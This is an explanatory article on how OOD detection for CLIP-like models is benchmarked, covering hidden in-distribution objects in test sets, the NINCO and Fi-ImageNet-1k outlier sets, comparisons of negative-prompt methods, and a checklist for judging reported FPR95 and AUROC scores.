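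Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". The "underwater" photos in Places mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, which are both ImageNet classes. Other images include ImageNet objects by accident, such as the zebras in the "striped" images in Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no ID object is visible in it, even in the background.

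### What a perfect detector would score

Let p be the share of images in an OOD set that show an ID object. If a detector accepts a share a of those images and a share f of the real outliers, its measured result is

$$\text{FPR95} = p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

If a fraction p of the Places images show an ID object, a perfect detector would accept about 95% of those images, as it would in ImageNet, and reject all the others. Its measured FPR95 would then be 0.95p instead of zero.

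| OOD set | Images with an ID object | Perfect detector | MCM | NegPrompt (original result) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 30.91% | 6.32% |
| SUN | 36.3% | 34.4% | 37.59% | 22.89% |
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 44.69% | 27.60% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 57.77% | 35.21% |
| Average | | 29.4% | 42.74% | 23.01% |

On average, NegPrompt accepts fewer test images than a perfect detector would. It accepts 27.60% of all the images in Places, so it must reject more than half of those that show an ID object, even if every image it accepts shows one. TINS accepts 6.72% on average, so it must reject at least three quarters of the images that show an ID object across the four sets.

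Rejecting these images isn't always a mistake in practice. A user who sorts photos of boats may not want a landscape with a tiny speedboat on the horizon. But once the average falls below about 30%, a lower figure no longer shows that a detector is better at recognising outliers. The detector may only have learned that wide scenes look different from ImageNet's photos of single objects. The 30% is approximate because it rests on samples of 400 images and the judgement of two teams.

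A weak model can also get credit for failing to detect a hidden ID object. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, an outlier photo of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A strong classifier recognised the oranges and accepted the photo, which counted as an error. A weaker one predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected the photo, which counted as a success.

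Test images that contain in-distribution (ID) objects can make two detectors look equally good when they are not. On the 400 images from Places, scoring images by a classifier's largest softmax probability gave an FPR95 of 59.5%. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, gave 58.3% with the same classifier. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with ID objects, the figures were 39.9% and 32.0%, so the gap grew from about one point to about eight.

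### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, more than half of which are species of animals, plants and fungi. They inspected every image themselves, using a classifier's top five guesses as a reminder of what to look for, and removed any image that showed part of an ID object or that they were unsure about.

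NINCO is much harder for CLIP than the usual test sets. Across the 64 outlier classes, MCM accepted an average of 79.8% of outliers with a ViT-B version of CLIP and 67.1% with a ViT-L version. The best ordinary classifier, which was trained on all of ImageNet and a larger collection, accepted 27.5%. Its rate varied widely by class, reaching 98% for Galápagos fur seals, which it usually classified as sea lions, and 84% for doughnuts, which it usually classified as bagels. Because an average hides this variation, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every outlier class.

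### An independent test of NegPrompt and ID-like prompts

In January 2025, Noda and colleagues published a comparison of CLIPN and MCM that also included learned negative prompts. Four of the five authors had written the LoCoOp paper, but none had worked on NegPrompt or ID-like prompts.

Noda and colleagues' near-OOD test, ImageNet-X, takes both ID images and outliers from ImageNet, so a detector can't succeed by noticing that they came from different collections. They sorted the 1,000 classes into 558 groups using WordNet's hierarchy and divided the groups between the ID and outlier sets, giving each 500 classes and 25,000 images. For example, Dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are outliers. Not every outlier has such a close relative among the ID classes, because at least 116 of the 558 groups must contain only one class.

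A second test, ImageNet-FS-X, keeps this split but changes the style by adding newly collected photos, artistic renditions and corrupted images. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, it changes the ID images and the outliers in the same way, so an unusual style doesn't indicate that an image is OOD.

The last two tests use the camera-trap photos and satellite images from the earlier comparison. These tests also include a change of conditions, because some photos come from new locations and some satellite images come from different years.

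CoOp, LoCoOp and NegPrompt were trained on 16 photos per ID class. ID-like prompts, which are slower to train, were trained on only one per class. The figures are AUROC, which Noda and colleagues averaged over three runs for each trained method. "Far" combines the iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O datasets, and "hard" combines NINCO and SSB-hard.

| Method | ImageNet-X | With style changes | Hard | Far | Camera traps | Satellite |
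|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.32% | 68.83% | 63.72% | 90.52% | 76.42% | 52.80% |
| NegLabel | 72.15% | 68.50% | 70.44% | 94.83% | 78.74% | 53.73% |
| EOE | 77.07% | 71.76% | 67.85% | 93.11% | 62.71% | 55.45% |
| CLIPN | 77.08% | 69.81% | 82.51% | 93.76% | 61.60% | 55.89% |
| CoOp | 76.63% | 69.41% | 67.54% | 92.38% | 71.35% | 56.44% |
| LoCoOp | 73.74% | 68.40% | 67.77% | 93.49% | 65.50% | 55.99% |
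| NegPrompt | 80.95% | 75.14% | 76.91% | 92.73% | 57.62% | 56.33% |
| ID-like prompts | 67.42% | 62.28% | 60.43% | 90.35% | 60.18% | 51.37% |

NegPrompt did best on ImageNet-X, nearly four percentage points ahead of CLIPN and EOE, and it stayed ahead when the style changed. Its advantage over CoOp, which learns only positive prompts, was 0.4 points on the far sets, 4.3 on ImageNet-X and 5.7 with the style changes. This is the best evidence so far that learned negative prompts help with outliers that resemble the known classes. The evidence applies only to a fixed class list, because NegPrompt had trained on photos of every ID class in the test. An AUROC of 80.95% means that in about one in five pairs of an outlier and an ID photo, the outlier still scores higher.

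On the camera-trap photos, NegPrompt had the lowest result in the table, almost 19 points below MCM. CLIP often can't tell these species apart, so the correct name may match a photo less closely than the negative prompts do. Better classification isn't enough to prevent the problem, since LoCoOp classified 43% to 45% of the ID photos correctly, more than NegPrompt, but was still 11 points worse than MCM at detection.

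ID-like prompts did worse than MCM on every test, including the near-OOD tests that should suit them best. Training on only one photo per class may be part of the reason. It may not explain all of the difference, though, because going from one photo to four in the original experiments improved average FPR95 by less than two points.

Noda and colleagues also conclude that trained methods lose more than untrained ones when the style changes, because training ties them to the style of the training photos. Their figures support this only weakly. The four trained methods lost an average of 5.9 points, and the untrained ones, including GL-MCM (not in the table), lost 5.3. CLIPN, which they count as untrained because it uses no ID photos, lost the most, and NegPrompt's loss of 5.8 points was close to MCM's 5.5.

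*COOkeD* (2025) found a similarly wide gap between near and far outliers for several CLIP methods that don't train on ID photos. It also found that NegLabel often did worse than MCM on ID classes that CLIP handles badly, such as textures. NegLabel's good result on camera traps may therefore not extend to other specialised images.

### Hidden ID objects in the harder tests

The "hard" column has the same flaw as Places. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 41.6% of the images they judged from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images to NINCO's 5,879. If Noda and colleagues used both sets in full, about 37% of their hard outliers show an ID object. A perfect detector would rank those images no lower than ordinary ID photos and all the others below them, so its AUROC would be

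$$1 - \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{0.37}{2} \approx 81\%$$

CLIPN's 82.51% is slightly above that, by an amount within the uncertainty of a 400-image sample. But a detector that scores only 77% on ImageNet-X is unlikely to be nearly perfect on other close outliers, so CLIPN probably rejects many photos that show an ID object, perhaps because they differ from ImageNet in other ways. Its lead on these sets is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

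ImageNet-X also has imperfect labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos and found that 33.3% need more than one label. For example, a photo officially labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk and a keyboard. If the split treats "computer mouse" as an outlier class and "desk" as an ID class, the test penalises a detector for accepting the photo. All the methods are tested on the same images, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their exact scores.

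### Outliers from ImageNet's own validation set

Volkov and colleagues also judged about 12% of the official labels to be wrong and found no object from any ImageNet class in 1,900 (3.8%) of the 50,000 validation photos. These photos distort the threshold, which is set to accept 95% of the validation photos and reject the other 2,500. If a good detector rejects all 1,900, it can reject only 600 of the rest, so its threshold accepts nearly 99% of the photos that do contain an ImageNet object. That threshold also accepts more outliers than one that accepts 95% of those photos.

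In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) turned such photos into a new set of outliers. They started with 2,597 photos that Volkov and colleagues had not assigned to any class. Two annotators examined each photo using a language model's description, a reverse image search, the official label and two lists of similar ImageNet classes. A third joined when they disagreed.

They found an ImageNet object after all in 962 of the photos and couldn't settle on a label for 980. The other 655 became Fi-ImageNet-1k, published in September 2026. If these 655 are the only true outliers among the validation photos, the threshold is distorted much less, and a good detector would accept about 96% of the photos that are truly in-distribution.

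The 655 photos show 522 different things outside the ImageNet classes, and 58% of them are animals. In just over half of the photos, the object is a close relative of the class on the official label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. Other mismatches are stranger, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool. All the photos came through the same collection process as the ID photos, so style is little help in telling them apart.

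Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than the earlier sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, with 21 detection scores and kept the best result for each set. FPR95 was 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 16.9% on NINCO. It averaged 22.6% on eleven older sets and 12.2% on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned.

Some of that difficulty comes from how the photos were selected. People had already mistaken every one of them for an ImageNet class, so the results apply to unusually deceptive outliers and don't show the error rate a user should expect. The set is also small, but the margin of error from random sampling is at most 3.9 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap.

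### Giving the detector the correct names

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight CLIP-like models with different lists of negative labels, keeping the photos and ID names the same. The table shows FPR95 for CLIP-B/16, SigLIP2-g (a much larger model from Google), and the average across all eight.

| Negative labels | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 87.0% | 71.8% | 77.8% |
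| WordNet, chosen as in NegLabel | 80.2% | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| EOE | 79.7% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| Language-model siblings | 73.4% | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| WordNet and siblings together | 71.7% | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| The 522 correct names | 33.6% | 6.0% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.4 generated 20 siblings for each ID class, meaning things that look like the class but lie just outside it, for about 19,600 labels in total. The sibling labels did better than those from WordNet because NegLabel selects words far from the ID names, while these outliers are close to those names. EOE also uses a language model to generate likely outliers, but here it produced only 500 for the whole list of classes.

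With the correct names, SigLIP2-g made about an eighth as many errors as it did with the siblings. Rozumnyi and colleagues infer that the models' embeddings (their image and text vectors) already contain enough information to separate these outliers from the ID classes. On this view, the main obstacle is the lack of a list of the correct names.

The comparison is a strong argument for the larger models, since five of the eight got below 10%. It is less convincing for CLIP-B/16, the model used for most results on negative prompts. CLIP-B/16 accepts a third of the outliers even when it is given the answers, and we can't expect a longer word list to fix that.

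The correct names are also taken from the test itself, as Rozumnyi and colleagues make clear, so no real detector could use this list. The list also has the advantage of containing almost no other names. A list that covered every possible outlier would include thousands of other names, and some of those would fit ID photos. When Rozumnyi and colleagues merged ten sets of siblings, increasing the list from 20 to about 74 names per class, average FPR95 rose from about 59% to 60.9%, even though the longer list can only have covered more of the outliers. Adding the 522 correct names to the 19,600 siblings would show how much of the 45-point gap is due to missing words.

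The best list also depends on the test. These are averages over the same eight models:

| Outliers | WordNet | Siblings | Both | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | – |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

Testing only on iNaturalist and Places would lead a researcher to discard the siblings, while testing only on Fi-ImageNet-1k would make WordNet seem of little use.

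Rozumnyi and colleagues didn't test learned negative prompts. A learned vector doesn't have to match any word, so it could in principle cover a tayra without anyone naming it. But training still has to find that vector, and photos of weasels don't show how a tayra differs from them. NegPrompt's lead on ImageNet-X suggests that it might help on their test, but the two tests are too different to estimate by how much.

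### Checking a reported score

Six details make a reported FPR95 or AUROC much easier to judge:

- **Backbone.** Which model produced the vectors, and on what data did it train? With the same kind of sibling list, switching from CLIP-B/16 to SigLIP2-g lowers FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k by 22 points, more than most new methods gain.
- **Shots.** How many labelled photos of each ID class did the method use? LSN was worse than CoOp with 16 per class, although it had done well with 64 or more.
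- **Seeds.** How many times did the researchers run the method, and how much did the results vary? CLIPN's three published runs ranged from 26.0% to 32.8%, and *COOkeD* couldn't reproduce its results at all. Lists from a language model vary too. EOE's average on Fi-ImageNet-1k had a standard deviation of 7.8 points between one generated list and the next.
- **Threshold data.** Which ID images set the 95% threshold? Most tests use the ID test images themselves, so the detector may reject far more than 5% of a user's ID images if their style is different.
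- **OOD overlap.** Do the outlier images contain ID objects? It also matters whether the negative labels include the outliers' own names, and whether the researchers chose their settings on the same outlier sets.
- **Access to test images.** Does the detector score each image on its own, or does it learn from the others, as AdaNeg and TINS do?
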